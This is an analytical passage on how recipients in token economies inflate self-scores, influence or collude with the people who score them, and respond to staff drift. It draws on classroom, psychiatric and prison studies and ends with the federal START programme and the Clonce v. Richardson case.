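Comparing the tokens issued with the tokens spent won't reveal a false score, because the token it earned is genuine. A recipient who keeps his own score doesn't need to deceive or frighten an aide to get a token. In the early 1970s, the psychologist K. Daniel O'Leary and his students at the State University of New York at Stony Brook began letting recipients score themselves. They hoped that disruptive children who learned to judge their own conduct would behave well without a teacher grading them. Other researchers tried self-scoring to save teachers' time. These experiments are the most direct test of what recipients do with power over the reward, because the designer can change who keeps the score without changing the target behaviour or the prizes.

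Inaccurate scores and bad behaviour are separate problems. Full marks are accurate if a boy behaved perfectly for the hour, but if he doubles his marks while working only as hard as before, the record becomes useless even though his behaviour hasn't changed. Schools have reason to care about both problems. *Self-management interventions for reducing challenging behaviors among school-age students*, a systematic review, describes self-management as widely used against classroom disruption, and lists self-rating and self-reward among its possible elements.

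### Two hospital classrooms with opposite results

Ken Kaufman and O'Leary published the first of the Stony Brook experiments in 1972. It had six phases and compared rewards with response costs among 16 disruptive adolescents in a psychiatric hospital's school. Drabman, another of O'Leary's students, recalled in 1987 that Kaufman had already collected the data for his dissertation when he added a phase in which the pupils rewarded themselves. The pupils remained well behaved during that phase.

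If the pupils were behaving well, they deserved most of the high marks they gave themselves and had little room to inflate them. But they were already behaving well when they took over the scoring, and good behaviour can last a few weeks after payment stops, as it did at Draper. A self-scoring phase added at the end of an experiment might finish before the good behaviour fades.

David Santogrossi, O'Leary and two colleagues tried and failed to repeat the result with adolescent boys in a psychiatric hospital school. *A Self-Control Procedure for the Maintenance of Nondisruptive Behavior* (Epstein and Goss, 1978) reports that when the boys could decide how many points they had earned, they overrated their behaviour and were often disruptive. The experiment clearly brought their conduct under control in only one of its seven phases, the first in which the teacher alone rated and rewarded them.

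Drabman and his fellow student Bob Spitalnik thought the switch from teacher rewards to self-reward had been too abrupt. Epstein and Goss doubted that the points were still working as rewards. Santogrossi and his colleagues had not stopped and restarted the payments to check, and halfway through the study the boys said they "no longer valued the prizes". If so, they had no reason to behave for them, which would explain the disruption. It explains the inflated ratings less well, because they had no reason to lie for the prizes either. They may have given themselves high marks because these were as easy to give as low ones. They may also have complained about the prizes to get better ones, which would be a mild form of countercontrol.

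A simpler explanation is that the boys could now get the points however they behaved, as in the free-token phases at Anna and Draper. By that reasoning, Santogrossi's result is to be expected, and the good behaviour of Kaufman's pupils needs explaining.

### Withdrawing the checks a little at a time

Drabman, Spitalnik and O'Leary tested the idea about abruptness in an after-school reading class, which they could watch through a one-way mirror. They recruited the eight worst-behaved children from the local district's special classes for serious behavioural problems. Before the tokens began, the children were so disruptive that the researchers feared the two volunteer teachers would not finish the programme.

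The teachers first ran an ordinary token economy, in which they rated the children's behaviour. The children then learned to rate themselves, and the researchers rewarded them for agreeing with the teacher. After that, each child received the points he or she claimed, unless the teacher checked the rating and found a discrepancy. The teachers picked children to check at random and gradually reduced the share they checked to zero, at which point a child could misbehave for an hour and still claim the maximum reward.

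The children continued to behave well, and they completed much more reading than they had before the programme. This is striking given which children the researchers had picked, but it may be a weak test of whether children will resist inflating their scores, because a child who would have behaved well anyway can score honestly without losing points. Each day the researchers gave no tokens for one of the four 15-minute periods, chosen at random, and the children behaved well and worked hard in those periods too. Something besides the points, perhaps habit or adult attention, was therefore helping to sustain their conduct.

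Random checks also make it hard for a child to tell when checking has ended. If a teacher checks one child in eight after each rating, a particular child has about an even chance of going five ratings without a check. The children could have realized sooner that checking had ended by noticing that the teacher no longer checked anyone, but some may have kept expecting checks after the last one.

According to Epstein and Goss, another team replicated the result in 1976. A related 1975 study found that the improvement carried over to other periods in the same setting but not to other places.

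### Answers in pen and marks in pencil

Inflation is hard to prove in conduct ratings, because a generous rating may be an honest opinion. *Pupils' Self-Scored Arithmetic Performance* (Hundert and Bucher, 1978) measured exaggeration directly in two special-education classes by using sums, which are either right or wrong.

The first class had four boys aged about ten. They did 20 minutes of arithmetic a day and wrote their answers in pen, so that they couldn't change them unnoticed. The correct answers then appeared on a screen, and the boys marked their own papers in pencil. While the class was leaving, the experimenter secretly marked the papers again. The boys marked accurately when nobody collected their scores, and their accuracy changed little when they handed their scores to the teacher on a folded slip of paper. When the scores earned points towards prizes, the boys exaggerated them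 greatly. Since they had marked accurately without rewards, carelessness and wishful thinking are poor explanations for the false marks.

The second class had 17 boys aged about 15. When the scores they gave themselves earned points, 13 of them were off by more than two problems a session. The researchers then checked every boy's marking in public, with penalties for inaccuracy or bonus points for accuracy, and 15 boys came within two problems of their true scores. After that the researchers checked only one randomly chosen boy per session, and 14 of the 17 stayed within the same margin.

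Checks this rare shouldn't deter a boy who cares only about points, unless the fine is large. If he adds one false point every session and has a one in 17 chance of a check, he gets away with it 16 times, on average, for each time he is caught, so he loses points overall only if the fine exceeds 16. The boys may have overestimated their chances of being caught, or minded the embarrassment more than the fine.

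Hundert and Bucher reduced the checks gradually for one group of boys and abruptly for another. Fourteen of the 17 boys stayed accurate, so the abrupt reduction doesn't seem to have brought back the earlier exaggeration. This is some evidence against Drabman's explanation of Santogrossi's failure. Whether a boy still faces an occasional check may matter more than how quickly the checks are reduced.

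Hundert and Batstone (1978), in *A Practical Procedure to Maintain Pupils' Accurate Self-Rating*, describe another experiment, with four pupils at a children's psychiatric facility. The teacher first marked the pupils' arithmetic, and then the pupils were rewarded for scores they gave themselves. Three of them exaggerated. When the researchers told the pupils to hand in their work and threatened to punish inaccurate marking, those three became highly accurate, although the researchers never carried out the threat. The fourth was accurate throughout. Self-scoring took half as much of the teacher's time as the usual marking, with or without the threat.

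These pupils marked so accurately that the teacher had little to punish, so they had no way of learning that the threat was a bluff. A pupil who kept cheating might have found out within a few days, as the men at Draper found out how often the staff missed their trips past the time clock.

The two experiments gave different results on whether false scores harmed the pupils' work. Hundert and Bucher found no systematic change in correct answers, whether the boys exaggerated or not, so the points had produced no improvement that cheating could undo. In Hundert and Batstone's experiment, the three pupils who exaggerated got more sums right only briefly while they could reward themselves. Once they faced the threat, their work improved markedly and stayed better. This fits the argument that a reward must depend on the behaviour, though three pupils are too few to settle the matter.

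### Choosing an easier standard

Recipients who decide how much work earns a reward can also get more reward for less work without giving a false score. Felixbrod and O'Leary studied children who set their own standards for schoolwork, and found that the standards became more lenient over repeated sessions.

This is a problem for the advice to involve recipients in making the rules. *Behavior Therapy* (Bishop and Blanchard, 1971), a guide for people who run prisons and reformatories, recommends that the client set the goals of treatment as far as possible and the specialist choose the methods. That division makes sense when the client wants help losing a fear, but it works less well when meeting a goal earns a prize, because a pupil who sets himself a low goal gets the prize sooner.

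### How long an honest pupil stayed honest

Epstein and Goss tried to design a scheme that one pupil could run almost alone for months. Ike, aged ten, was the most disruptive child in an informally run class. He called out an average of 14.3 times per half hour, which fell to 2.6 when observers gave him points for being quiet, staying in his seat and working. He then received 30 points a day whatever he did, and his behaviour got worse again. Ike asked for the old rule back, saying "I've had nothing to work for this way".

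Once the researchers knew that the points worked, they tested whether Ike could score himself. They offered him three extra points each time he guessed his score to within one point. His guesses closely followed the observers' scores and were not consistently too high or too low. Then they gave him a booklet in which he rated himself from one to ten every morning and afternoon. If the teacher agreed with a rating and signed it, the points doubled; otherwise, Ike kept the points he had given himself.

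This bonus favors honesty only when Ike has behaved fairly well. After a morning that deserves eight, an honest rating earns him 16 points with the teacher's signature, while claiming ten earns him ten without it. After a morning that deserves three, an honest rating earns six and claiming ten still earns ten. Lying therefore earns him more after any morning that deserves less than five, even if the teacher never signs a false rating.

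Ike could have exploited this easily by writing ten twice a day. Even if he never received a signature, he would have reached 200 points in ten school days, enough for game time and an extra break for the whole class. Yet he kept seeking the teacher's signature, and the teacher agreed with about two thirds of his ratings through the end of the school year. The other third could include honest differences of opinion as well as inflation.

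His behaviour worsened at first when he began to run the scheme himself. He called out 7.5 times per half hour, about half his rate before any rewards but well above his lowest. On a single day of observation six weeks later, he called out 3.8 times per half hour. He kept using the booklet for more than two months after the experiment's last phase, and stopped only because the school year ended. He was one boy, and his reward was mostly game time with the school psychologist, so the result is weak evidence of what a longer period or a more valuable prize would have done.

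Epstein and Goss mention a 1976 study of second graders who worked well for several months under self-control methods without first receiving external rewards. *Self-Evaluation Token System Versus an External Evaluation Token System Alone* (Wood and Flynn, 1978) compared the two ways of scoring room-cleaning among six boys, aged 10 to 15, whom a juvenile court had sent to a Florida group home. After payment ended, rooms stayed cleaner if the boys had learned to evaluate their own work than if only adults had scored it. A boy has no reason to inflate a score that earns nothing, so this is better evidence for self-evaluation as a way to teach a habit than as a way to decide pay.

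The evidence that pupils score themselves honestly when their scores earn rewards covers a few months at most, and usually someone could still check the scores. The pupils who cheated least either expected occasional checks or earned a bonus for accuracy, and an adult could compare their claims with a page of sums or with what the teacher had just seen. The main exception is the eight children in Drabman's study, who continued to behave well after the checks stopped.

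These adults let their pupils do the scoring but could take it back the next day, so the pupils gained control over their scores but not over the teacher. The experiments therefore show what happens when nobody is checking, not what happens when recipients are strong enough to stop the checks. A prisoner who can frighten an officer into leaving him alone may be just as free to claim what he likes, but no experimenter can restore accuracy there by drawing one name a day to check.

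### When recipients score one another

At Achievement Place, a family-style group home for boys in Kansas, one boy served as manager and awarded or deducted the others' points based on their work. Living with them would help him notice unfinished jobs, but he also had to go on living with them after he judged their work. If boys take turns as manager, each has a reason to be lenient this week in return for leniency next week, even if they never discuss it.

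Adults can weaken such an arrangement by inspecting the work and making the manager's own points depend on it. He then has to fine a boy who leaves a sink dirty or lose points himself. But he can get a clean bathroom by bullying the weakest boy into cleaning all of it, and an adult who inspects only the bathroom won't notice.

The home's list of fines is good evidence that its founders worried about cheating. Athabasca University's *Behaviors and the Number of Points That They Earned or Lost* reproduces the list from a 1968 paper. The fine was 300 points for arguing, up to 1,000 for disobeying, and 10,000 for stealing, lying or cheating. At the daily prices published three years later, 10,000 points would buy one of every standard privilege: games, snacks, television, a dollar of allowance, permission to leave the home and savings towards a gift. The fines don't show how often the boys cheated,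 or whether managers took favours or made threats.

Smith and Fowler (1984), in *Positive Peer Pressure*, studied a kindergarten class for children with behavioural problems. Some pupils acted as monitors, awarding points to classmates for taking part and not being disruptive while the class moved between activities. The monitors reliably gave the points their classmates had earned. But once adults stopped correcting their mistakes, the monitors often gave points for bad behaviour as well and rarely withheld any.

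Almost all of these errors were too lenient, as we would expect if recipients put pressure on whoever scores them. But a five-year-old may also hand out every point without any deal or threat, because refusing one upsets a friend or because always giving a point is the simplest rule to remember. Their classmates' disruption also stayed low, so the scores stopped distinguishing good behaviour from bad before the behaviour itself got worse. An adult who read only the points would have judged the class as a whole roughly correctly, but could not have identified the child who was misbehaving.

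Collusion should be more tempting when a whole group shares the reward. Classmates competing for one prize have a reason to object to each other's false scores, but nobody in the class loses if a false score earns them all a longer break. Ike's points earned his classmates an extra break whether or not he had scored himself honestly. Epstein and Goss often saw them supporting him when they first shared the reward, but observers still kept the score then, so the only useful help was to encourage him to behave. After he took over the booklet, they could have told him to write more tens instead. There is no sign that they did, though a teacher would have had trouble overhearing it because the room was almost constantly noisy.

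### Sixteen prisoners and a second observer

The prisoners in *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* had less control over their scores than Ike, because staff kept a separate record of each day and corrected any man whose evening report was false. The 16 men, aged 30 to 70, lived in a maximum-security treatment prison in Italy. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of four. The groups began earning tokens one day apart, after three to six days of observation.

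During the first few days, staff recorded aggression by all 16 men every day, and most of the men also injured themselves. Recorded incidents fell as soon as the tokens began, and there were none from day 24 until the scheme ended on day 40. In three further days without tokens, one man damaged property and injured himself, and the other 15 had no recorded incidents.

Seven tokens bought a pastry or similar food on Saturday, and a man with fewer got nothing. A perfect record for the whole scheme earned an extra telephone call to his family and a small party. These rewards were small, but a man could lose both through a single bad day, so he had a strong reason to hide his first incident. Once he had lost a day's token, he had much less reason to behave for the rest of the week. Rewarding each good day separately would have reduced both problems.

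The independent check was better than in most token economies. A second observer followed the staff on 75% of the days, chosen at random, and kept a separate record without talking to them. The two records agreed on all of those days. This makes it unlikely that officers invented good days to please the warden, who had asked for the programme.

But the observer walked around with the staff, so both could miss the same incident. They counted as agreeing if they recorded the same daily total, even if they disagreed about which man was responsible. After the incidents stopped, they agreed because both recorded zero. The men were also locked in their cells from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., and the observer followed their daytime schedule. A man could have cut or burned himself at night without either record showing it, although someone might have noticed the wound later.

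The researchers graphed only the staff's records and gave no count of false reports. They also could not separate the effect of the tokens from that of the nightly questions, since both started together. To find out how honest the prisoners were, they would have needed to compare each man's uncorrected evening answer with the staff's record, and then with what a nurse found the next morning.

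## Whether recipients bend the staff or staff drift unaided

An aide who gives a patient tokens despite an unmade bed may have learned to avoid an argument with the patient, or may have drifted from the rules without any pressure. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a case where either the recipients changed how they treated the staff, or supervision changed while the recipients stayed much the same. Psychologists produced a few cases of each kind in the 1970s.

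### Rewards that nobody planned

The earliest evidence comes from observational studies of institutions that nobody had redesigned. *The reinforcement of behavior in institutional settings* (Buehler, Patterson and Furniss, 1966) reports three studies in institutions for delinquent children, in which observers coded how inmates and staff responded to one another. Delinquent responses tended to be rewarded and conforming ones punished. The rewards for delinquency also tended to be nonverbal, which makes them hard to police, because an officer can more easily fine a boy for swearing at a teacher than fine another boy for grinning about it.

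A token economy in such a place has to compete with immediate rewards that require nothing of the giver. Gelfand, Gelfand and Dobson reported a related problem in a mental hospital in 1967, where staff, as well as other patients, rewarded patients' symptoms.

*Youths as behavior change agents in an institution*, a California master's thesis (Carstens, 1975), reports that Buehler and his colleagues suggested that delinquent peer groups shape the staff as well as one another. But observers can't tell from watching who rewards whom which side started it. An aide may comfort a shouting patient because he has taught her that comfort stops the noise, or because she thinks comforting people is a nurse's job and would do the same for a patient who never shouted.

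John Atthowe saw the second kind of leniency, which staff show without pressure from recipients, in the programme he ran with Leonard Krasner at Palo Alto. In a short recollection in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Atthowe (1981) says the nurses were already committed to giving patients tender loving care regardless of what the patients did. This habit predated the tokens, so patients who wanted tokens cannot have caused it.

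### Pupils who trained their teachers

Several researchers tested recipients' influence directly by teaching pupils to change adults' behaviour. In a 1971 study that Carstens describes, Graubard, Rosenberg and Miller worked with children whom their school regarded as deviant, aiming to get them more praise and less criticism and punishment. The children first recorded their teacher's remarks to them and sorted these into positive and negative. They then learned to look at the teacher and respond warmly after a positive remark, and to look away and ignore him after a negative one, using eye contact as an aide uses tokens with a patient.

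In 1974, Sherman and Cormier gave pupils tangible rewards for behaving better, and the teacher's remarks became more positive and less negative. Craigie and Garcia repeated the idea with six boys and two teachers in *Effects of Child Behavior Change on Teacher Verbal Behavior* (1978). As the boys improved, a much larger share of the teachers' remarks responded to good behaviour, largely because there was more of it to respond to. This explanation is simpler than pupils shaping a teacher by being pleasant to teach.

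Suppose a teacher comments on one in five of the things a boy does, good or bad. If 40% of what the boy does is good, about 40% of the comments will be about good behaviour. If the boy improves to 80%, that share will rise to about 80%, although the teacher is following the same rule. To show that the teacher had changed, a researcher would have to measure what share of the good acts he responded to, and what share of the bad. Craigie and Garcia also pointed out that the boys' improvement did not depend on anything the teachers did, so it could not have rewarded the teachers for any particular habit. They left open whether teachers find better behaviour rewarding.

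The objection does not apply to every such experiment. Carstens cites a paper in which Shunk, Dickinson and Lutzker trained a class of delinquents in an institution to reduce a teacher's smoking. Having more good behaviour to talk about would not by itself make a teacher smoke less.

Recipients can also change an assessor's opinion of them without changing much else. In a 1975 study that Carstens summarises, Werner and colleagues taught youths to answer police officers politely, show understanding and say they intended to reform. A policeman then rated them as less suspicious and less likely to be taken into custody. The training covered what to say and how to look while saying it. The ratings did not measure whether the youths reformed, which an officer awarding points for attitude might find just as hard to judge.

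Gorney-Krupsaw, Atwater and colleagues (1981), in *Improving Social Interactions Between Learning Disabled Adolescents and Teachers*, had much less success. They taught six boys at a Kansas junior high school to start friendly exchanges with teachers, respond to requests and ask for individual help. They were encouraged partly by earlier work, including a 1977 study by Polirstok and Greer in which one difficult pupil learned to reinforce four teachers. The boys learned the skills in training but did not use them consistently in class. Negative exchanges fell and neutral ones rose, but the boys got no more positive attention from their teachers.

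Even so, the teachers came to see the boys' classroom behaviour as more appropriate. They may have been right, since unpleasant exchanges had become rarer, or they may have been responding to a few good moments. The difference would matter in a token economy, because a teacher who awards points for general good conduct does so based on her impression of it.

Psychiatric patients, like pupils, can use these methods. *Teaching Chronic Psychiatric Inpatients to Use Differential Attention* describes a 26-bed state hospital ward where, for nine months, patients attended two half-hour classes a week on praising one another's good behaviour and ignoring the rest. It reports that the frequency of 21 behaviours doubled among the 13 patients measured. The patients were helping the ward reach its own goals and practising on each other, which is easier than changing an aide's behaviour. But their success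 makes it harder to assume that long-stay patients cannot influence anyone.

### Five youths and their counsellors

Carstens came closest to a test inside a custodial institution. She worked on a hall of about 50 youths, aged 14 to 18, at the O. H. Close School near Stockton, California, a closed school for boys serving time for offences from petty theft to murder. The hall already had an incentive system. She chose five of about 20 volunteers to change the behaviour of five counsellors, who knew the purpose and had agreed to take part.

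One group of youths wanted more praise and less criticism. Another wanted fewer threats, which they defined as statements that they would be punished if they did not do something. A typical threat was that a boy would go to bed early unless he took his feet off a chair. The youths counted these remarks at the assemblies before meals, when counsellors took attendance and talked about the day. After some weeks they showed each counsellor a graph of his own record and asked him to change. They later gave two counsellors a second treatment, telling them the day's count after every assembly and praising them for improvement.

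The table gives the average number of threats per assembly.

| Counsellor | Before | After the graph | With regular feedback and praise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Second | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.57 | 0.18 | Not used | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0 | Not used | 0.17 |

The fifth counsellor rarely made threats, so the youths left him alone. The results for praise were less clear, because praise varied too much between assemblies for anyone to attribute a change to the treatment.

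Carstens started the treatment with different counsellors at different times, a method called a multiple baseline design. If each man improves only after his own treatment starts, a general change in the institution is unlikely to explain the improvement. The third counsellor's results departed slightly from this pattern, because his threats had already begun to fall after the first two got their second treatment. He may have heard from them what the youths were counting. The numbers were also small. The second counsellor's follow-up average of 0.17 was one threat in six assemblies.

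The youths had reason to exaggerate the faults of counsellors they disliked, but Carstens kept her own count in 62 of the 102 sessions on threats, and it matched theirs every time. She acknowledged that agreement was easy because the count was usually zero or one, but this was still a better check than most token economies made on their staff.

Once the youths were scoring them, the counsellors behaved rather like recipients. Some started adding "and that's not a threat" to remarks that sounded like one. The youths had explained that stating a rule and its penalty as two separate facts was not a threat, so a counsellor could lower his count by rewording the same warning. During the follow-up, two counsellors planned an assembly so that they could give plenty of praise. One counsellor also kept the count himself for four sessions, with nobody checking him. Some of the improvement may have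 been only a change of wording, though none of this proves that the improvement was false.

A drop in criticism is also not necessarily an improvement. The youths counted "The day room is a mess today" as a negative remark. If the room was a mess, the remark was accurate, and a counsellor who stopped making such remarks may simply have become lenient. Carstens did not measure whether the day room got any cleaner.

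She concluded that her results confirmed the suggestion that youths shape and control staff. They do show that youths in custody can change how staff talk to them, at least when the staff have agreed to it. They don't establish that this happens in everyday life, because on an ordinary hall nobody gives the boys data cards, graphs and the counsellors' consent. Still, the boys seem not to have depended entirely on her help, since they needed little training to pick out what they wanted to change and began praising counsellors for good remarks before she had mentioned reinforcement.

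The youths' early praise seems not to have worked. Each time, the counsellor made fewer positive remarks at the next assembly. But the youths had praised him after unusually good sessions, and a more ordinary session would normally have followed anyway.

### Double penalties at a Tennessee penal farm

The best evidence for unaided drift comes from a change in supervision that was not planned as an experiment. *Effect of the Absence of Close Supervision* (Bassett and Blanchard, 1977) describes a token economy at the Shelby County Penal Farm in Tennessee between October 1973 and August 1974. Enrollment varied from seven to 19 inmates. Each man carried a card that showed the points he had earned, spent and lost in fines, with daily totals and his savings.

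At first a full-time director supervised the programme, and a consultant came two days a month. The director then took leave and returned only to consult, for a day or two a month. During this period the behavioural technicians, who ran the scheme from day to day, relied more and more on punishment. Under the original rule, a man earned points for completing a task and got nothing for failing one. For a failed task, the technicians withheld the points and also fined him. Significantly more men dropped out.

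The second penalty matters more than it may seem. If a task is worth 60 points, as at Draper, and the fine for failing it is also 60, a man who passes three inspections out of four averages 45 points per inspection under the original rule and 30 under the new one. A man who passes half of them drops from 30 points to zero. He still does half the work but earns nothing for it, so he may as well leave.

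At Shelby the staff drifted against the inmates, and the main known change was that the director was away. Pressure from the inmates does not explain this drift, because it should have made the staff more lenient. The staff at Draper who grew careless about checking the cellblock had drifted in the men's favour, as had the prison guards Gresham Sykes described, who overlooked offences to keep the peace.

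Skinner's broader idea of control could still give the inmates a role. If a man stops arguing when a technician fines him, the quiet rewards her for fining, and she is likely to do it again. The inmates would then have shaped the staff unintentionally and to their own disadvantage. This could well have happened, but it would hardly count as recipients gaining power. Skinner's other claim, that people in control tend to mistreat those who cannot resist, fits Shelby better, since the men's main recourse seems to have been to quit.

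The evidence has the weaknesses of any natural experiment. Men joined and left during the eleven months, and a more troublesome group would have drawn more fines whoever was in charge. That would not explain why technicians began to fine men for failures that had only gone unrewarded under the original rules. The director began the analysis after returning, and might have been inclined to conclude that the programme had suffered without a director. Bassett and Blanchard blamed the way staff had applied the method, not the method itself, and recommended on-site supervision of all prison rehabilitation programmes.

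The technicians' habit seems to have been common. Carstens, citing two earlier works, one on a token economy for young offenders, observes that staff tend to use incentive systems to control bad behaviour instead of teaching good behaviour. A technician can impose a fine immediately, without getting up from her desk, but she has to go and look at a man's floor before she can reward him for cleaning it.

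A more recent case shows both kinds of error at one institution. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic for children in custody*, an analysis of inspection reports, quotes an October 2020 report on a secure training centre, a type of institution that holds children in custody in England. Some staff were reluctant to impose sanctions because they expected colleagues not to enforce them, and children said they could do what they wanted without being punished. The green cards that staff were meant to give as rewards were not readily available, so children who behaved well could miss out.

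Fear of the children might explain why some staff let sanctions drop, but it does not explain the shortage of green cards, which was a failure of supply. The reluctant staff were also responding to one another. An officer who imposes a sanction alone has to argue with the child, and if the next shift cancels the sanction, she has argued for nothing. So leniency can spread among staff even when the children's behaviour stays the same.

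### Debts that recipients cannot work off

Harsh scoring does more damage when fines build up. In one token economy for chronic mental patients, accumulated fines had shut patients out. Doty, McInnis and Paul dealt with this in 1974 through a new rule for repaying fines, which brought the patients back.

The repayment rule affects how soon a patient can spend what she earns. Suppose she earns ten tokens a day, owes 200, and can't buy anything until she has repaid the debt. She must work for 20 days before she can buy a cigarette. Until then her work has no visible reward, and patients at Anna stopped going to their jobs under that condition. If the ward instead takes half her earnings and lets her spend the rest, she needs 40 days to clear the debt but can buy something on the first day.

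The drawback of the gentler rule is that new fines may bother her less. Another 20 tokens of debt adds four days to a repayment period that already seems endless, but doesn't change what she can spend today. A designer could restore her reason to behave today, whatever she did last month, by letting her buy only on days when she has made a payment and had no new fine.

Draper's rules were stricter than either version because debts there also grew by 10% a day. On a debt of 3,600 points, the daily interest would have equalled the 360 points a man could earn from all the basic chores, so he could never have cleared the debt through those chores alone. A few weeks of the scoring used at Shelby could have put men more than 3,600 points in debt, so Milan and colleagues had reason to keep fines rare and balances visible.

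Debt also weakens the deterrent to cheating. A patient who can still earn her cigarettes honestly risks losing them if staff catch her stealing, but that threat means little to one who is already 20 days from her next purchase. Staff who drift towards harshness can therefore cause theft and trade that a later visitor would blame on the patients, and the technicians might then respond with more fines.

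### Feedback, supervision and pay for staff

If staff drift, the obvious behavioural remedy is to use operant techniques on them too. In 1970, Panyan and colleagues tried the least expensive version, which a supervisor can keep up every week: they gave attendants feedback on their use of the techniques. But as in any scheme that counts work, attendants who fill in the record can make it look better without doing more work.

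Pomerleau, Bobrove and Smith (1973), in *Rewarding Psychiatric Aides for the Behavioral Improvement of Assigned Patients*, compared feedback with money and supervision. They assigned patients to particular aides and measured many behaviours. Patients behaved better when their aides received figures on the patients' improvement. Cash awards that did not depend on the patients' behaviour had little effect, but awards that did were associated with better behaviour, as was direct supervision of the aides' work with patients. Requiring the aides to consult the psychology staff about their patients did not help.

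The results on supervision agree well with Shelby, where a visiting director could not replace a resident one. A supervisor who watches an aide with a patient can correct her on the spot, while one who discusses the patient with her later depends on her account. The patients' behaviour deteriorated when the programme ended, which suggests that feedback and pay have to continue for as long as the hospital wants their effects, as tokens had to for the men at Draper.

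Aides whose pay depends on patients' scores have a reason to inflate them, as teachers would under Holland's proposal to reward them for their pupils' progress. The gains with contingent cash are good evidence of better care if independent observers scored the patients. If the aides supplied the scores, generous marking could produce the same figures, because inflated scores would also rise when money depended on them and fall when it stopped.

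The officer's condition in the earlier model shows how much difference this makes. He scores honestly when aP ≥ h, where a is the share of scores the designer audits, P is the penalty for a false one, and h is what recipients can offer or threaten. If the hospital also pays him w for each good score, the condition becomes:

aP ≥ h + w

With P = 20, a bonus of 5 and no pressure from patients, the designer has to audit 25% of the scores. If patients add pressure worth 3, the share rises to 40%. With that pressure but no bonus, it would be 15%.

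When aides are paid for a patient's improvement, they can inflate it by scoring the patient too low at the start. Suppose a patient deserves six out of ten in the first week and eight in the last. An aide who scores her two and then eight reports an improvement of six points when the real one was two. An ordinary audit of the final week would miss this because the final score is accurate. To catch it, the hospital has to check the scores before it starts paying for improvement, ideally before the aides know that it will.

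Having outsiders do the scoring removes the aide's temptation, but outsiders have preferences too. *Treatment of Chronic Patients by Therapy Aides* describes a three-month trial on four wards, two of which received treatments designed by the aides. Nursing staff and an investigator each rated patients before and after. The nursing staff's ratings showed no overall effect, only an improvement among the men, while the investigators found significant improvement among both men and women.

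The aides and nurses gave a less favourable report than the investigators, so staff do not always favour their own programme. The aides and nurses may have been stricter because they saw the patients all day, including at their worst. The investigators saw less of the patients and may have wanted a good result, since a successful pilot project usually suits the people who run it. A hospital that wanted to pay its aides for patients' progress would do better to use raters who did not know which wards were receiving the treatment.

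## What happened when recipients gained lawyers and public allies

In the early 1970s, American prisoners and mental patients gained allies among lawyers, federal judges, members of Congress and the press. A patient who shouted at an aide could influence only that aide, but these allies could influence the aide's employers. If token economies decay as their recipients gain power, the effect should be easiest to see in this period.

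In *Token and Taboo* (1973), Wexler saw legal ideas from the prisoners' rights movement spreading to mental patients. He thought patients might win more sympathy than prisoners because patients faced no law-and-order backlash. Prison cases were also multiplying. In *Court Challenges to Prison Behavior Modification Programs*, Goldberger analysed an Illinois case, Armstrong v. Bensinger, and wrote that a growing number of prisons were imposing such programmes on unwilling men. The fullest evidence comes from a federal prison hospital in Springfield, Missouri.

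### Eight levels at Springfield

In September 1972 the Federal Bureau of Prisons opened a programme called START, short for Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training. It took men from segregation, where prisons hold troublesome inmates apart from the rest. Wardens nominated the men and headquarters chose among them; the men had no say. The goal was to make them fit to live among other prisoners, not to prepare them for release. *Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, describes the rules and what became of each man.

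A man spent his first week on an orientation level and then had eight more levels to climb. Under the final version of the rules, staff rated him every day as acceptable or unacceptable in twelve areas, such as hygiene, conduct and work. He needed 20 "good days" to leave the first level, 25 to leave the second and 30 to leave each of the next five. That makes 195 good days, so a man who earned one every day could finish in about six and a half months, though the staff expected most successful men to take eight or nine.

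The higher levels also required runs of good days. To leave the seventh, a man needed 20 in a row within his last 25. If each day independently has a 95% chance of a good rating, the chance that any particular 20 days are all good is only 36%. A bad rating from one officer on one morning could therefore delay him by weeks, which gave him a strong reason to please the officers or frighten them.

On the orientation level a man got two showers and at most two hours of recreation a week. He could have a Bible and his hometown newspaper, but not *Ebony*, Marxist books or the Muslim newspaper *Muhammad Speaks*. He had no television, radio or canteen. As he rose, he got more reading matter and time out of his cell. He could make brushes for 21 to 31 cents an hour and spend up to $35 a month in the canteen. If he finished, the staff recommended restoring all the "good time" (days off his sentence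 for good behaviour) he had forfeited.

The Bureau's director, Norman Carlson, told Congress that START did not use a token economy, but the staff described men earning points for acceptable behaviour and exchanging them for goods.

### How many men refused or resisted

The Bureau had expected 30 to 35 men at a time and never had more than 15. Over 18 months it sent 23, whose records averaged about 13 major disciplinary incidents each. GAO lists why each man left, and the reasons add up as follows:

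| Outcome | Men |
|---|---|
| Completed the programme | 7 |
| In the upper levels when it closed, and counted as completing it | 3 |
| Refused to take part | 4 |
| Took part but removed as disruptive | 2 |
| Removed after a hostage incident | 1 |
| Unsuitable | 3 |
| Psychotic, and so never eligible | 2 |
| Released to state authorities | 1 |

Seven of the 23 men, or 30%, refused, disrupted the programme or left after the hostage incident. Carlson gave a more favourable account in the hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (1974), saying that START had helped ten of the 19 men who took part, a success rate of 53%. Measured against all 23 men, the rate is 43%, or 30% without the three who counted as graduates because the programme closed. Leaving out the four who refused would reduce the total from 23 to 19, but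 neither Carlson nor the auditors explain the difference.

Refusing did not keep a man at Springfield much longer than cooperating. Under the rules, staff would recommend a man's removal if he refused for a year. The four who refused stayed about twelve months on average, and the seven who completed the levels stayed about ten. Some of those seven had to wait because other prisons would not accept them. Wexler had asked whether token wards that gave up on people after a fixed period would encourage them to fail until the period ended. A man who hated START could do this if he accepted a bare cell and about two more months there, although he would probably be sent to another segregation unit afterward.

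The building was too small to house the levels separately. Men on the lower levels shouted abuse at those who had moved up and gained privileges, and urged them to fight the programme. The men on the higher levels often reacted.

### The lawsuit

Some of the prisoners went to court on their own. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union's National Prison Project, legal aid offices and the federal public defender then took up their cases, which the court combined. Sagar's (2006) case summary dates the filing to 20 July 1973, the same month the last three men entered START. Wardens may have become wary of a programme under attack or run out of suitable men.

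In *Clonce v. Richardson* (1974), the judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri set out the facts, most of which the prisoners and the Bureau agreed on. Both sides accepted that no prisoner had received notice or a hearing before his transfer, and that staff continually watched and listened to the men to rate their progress. They also agreed that the windows in some cell doors had been covered for up to six weeks. This was done to stop those men from disturbing the others, and it isolated them.

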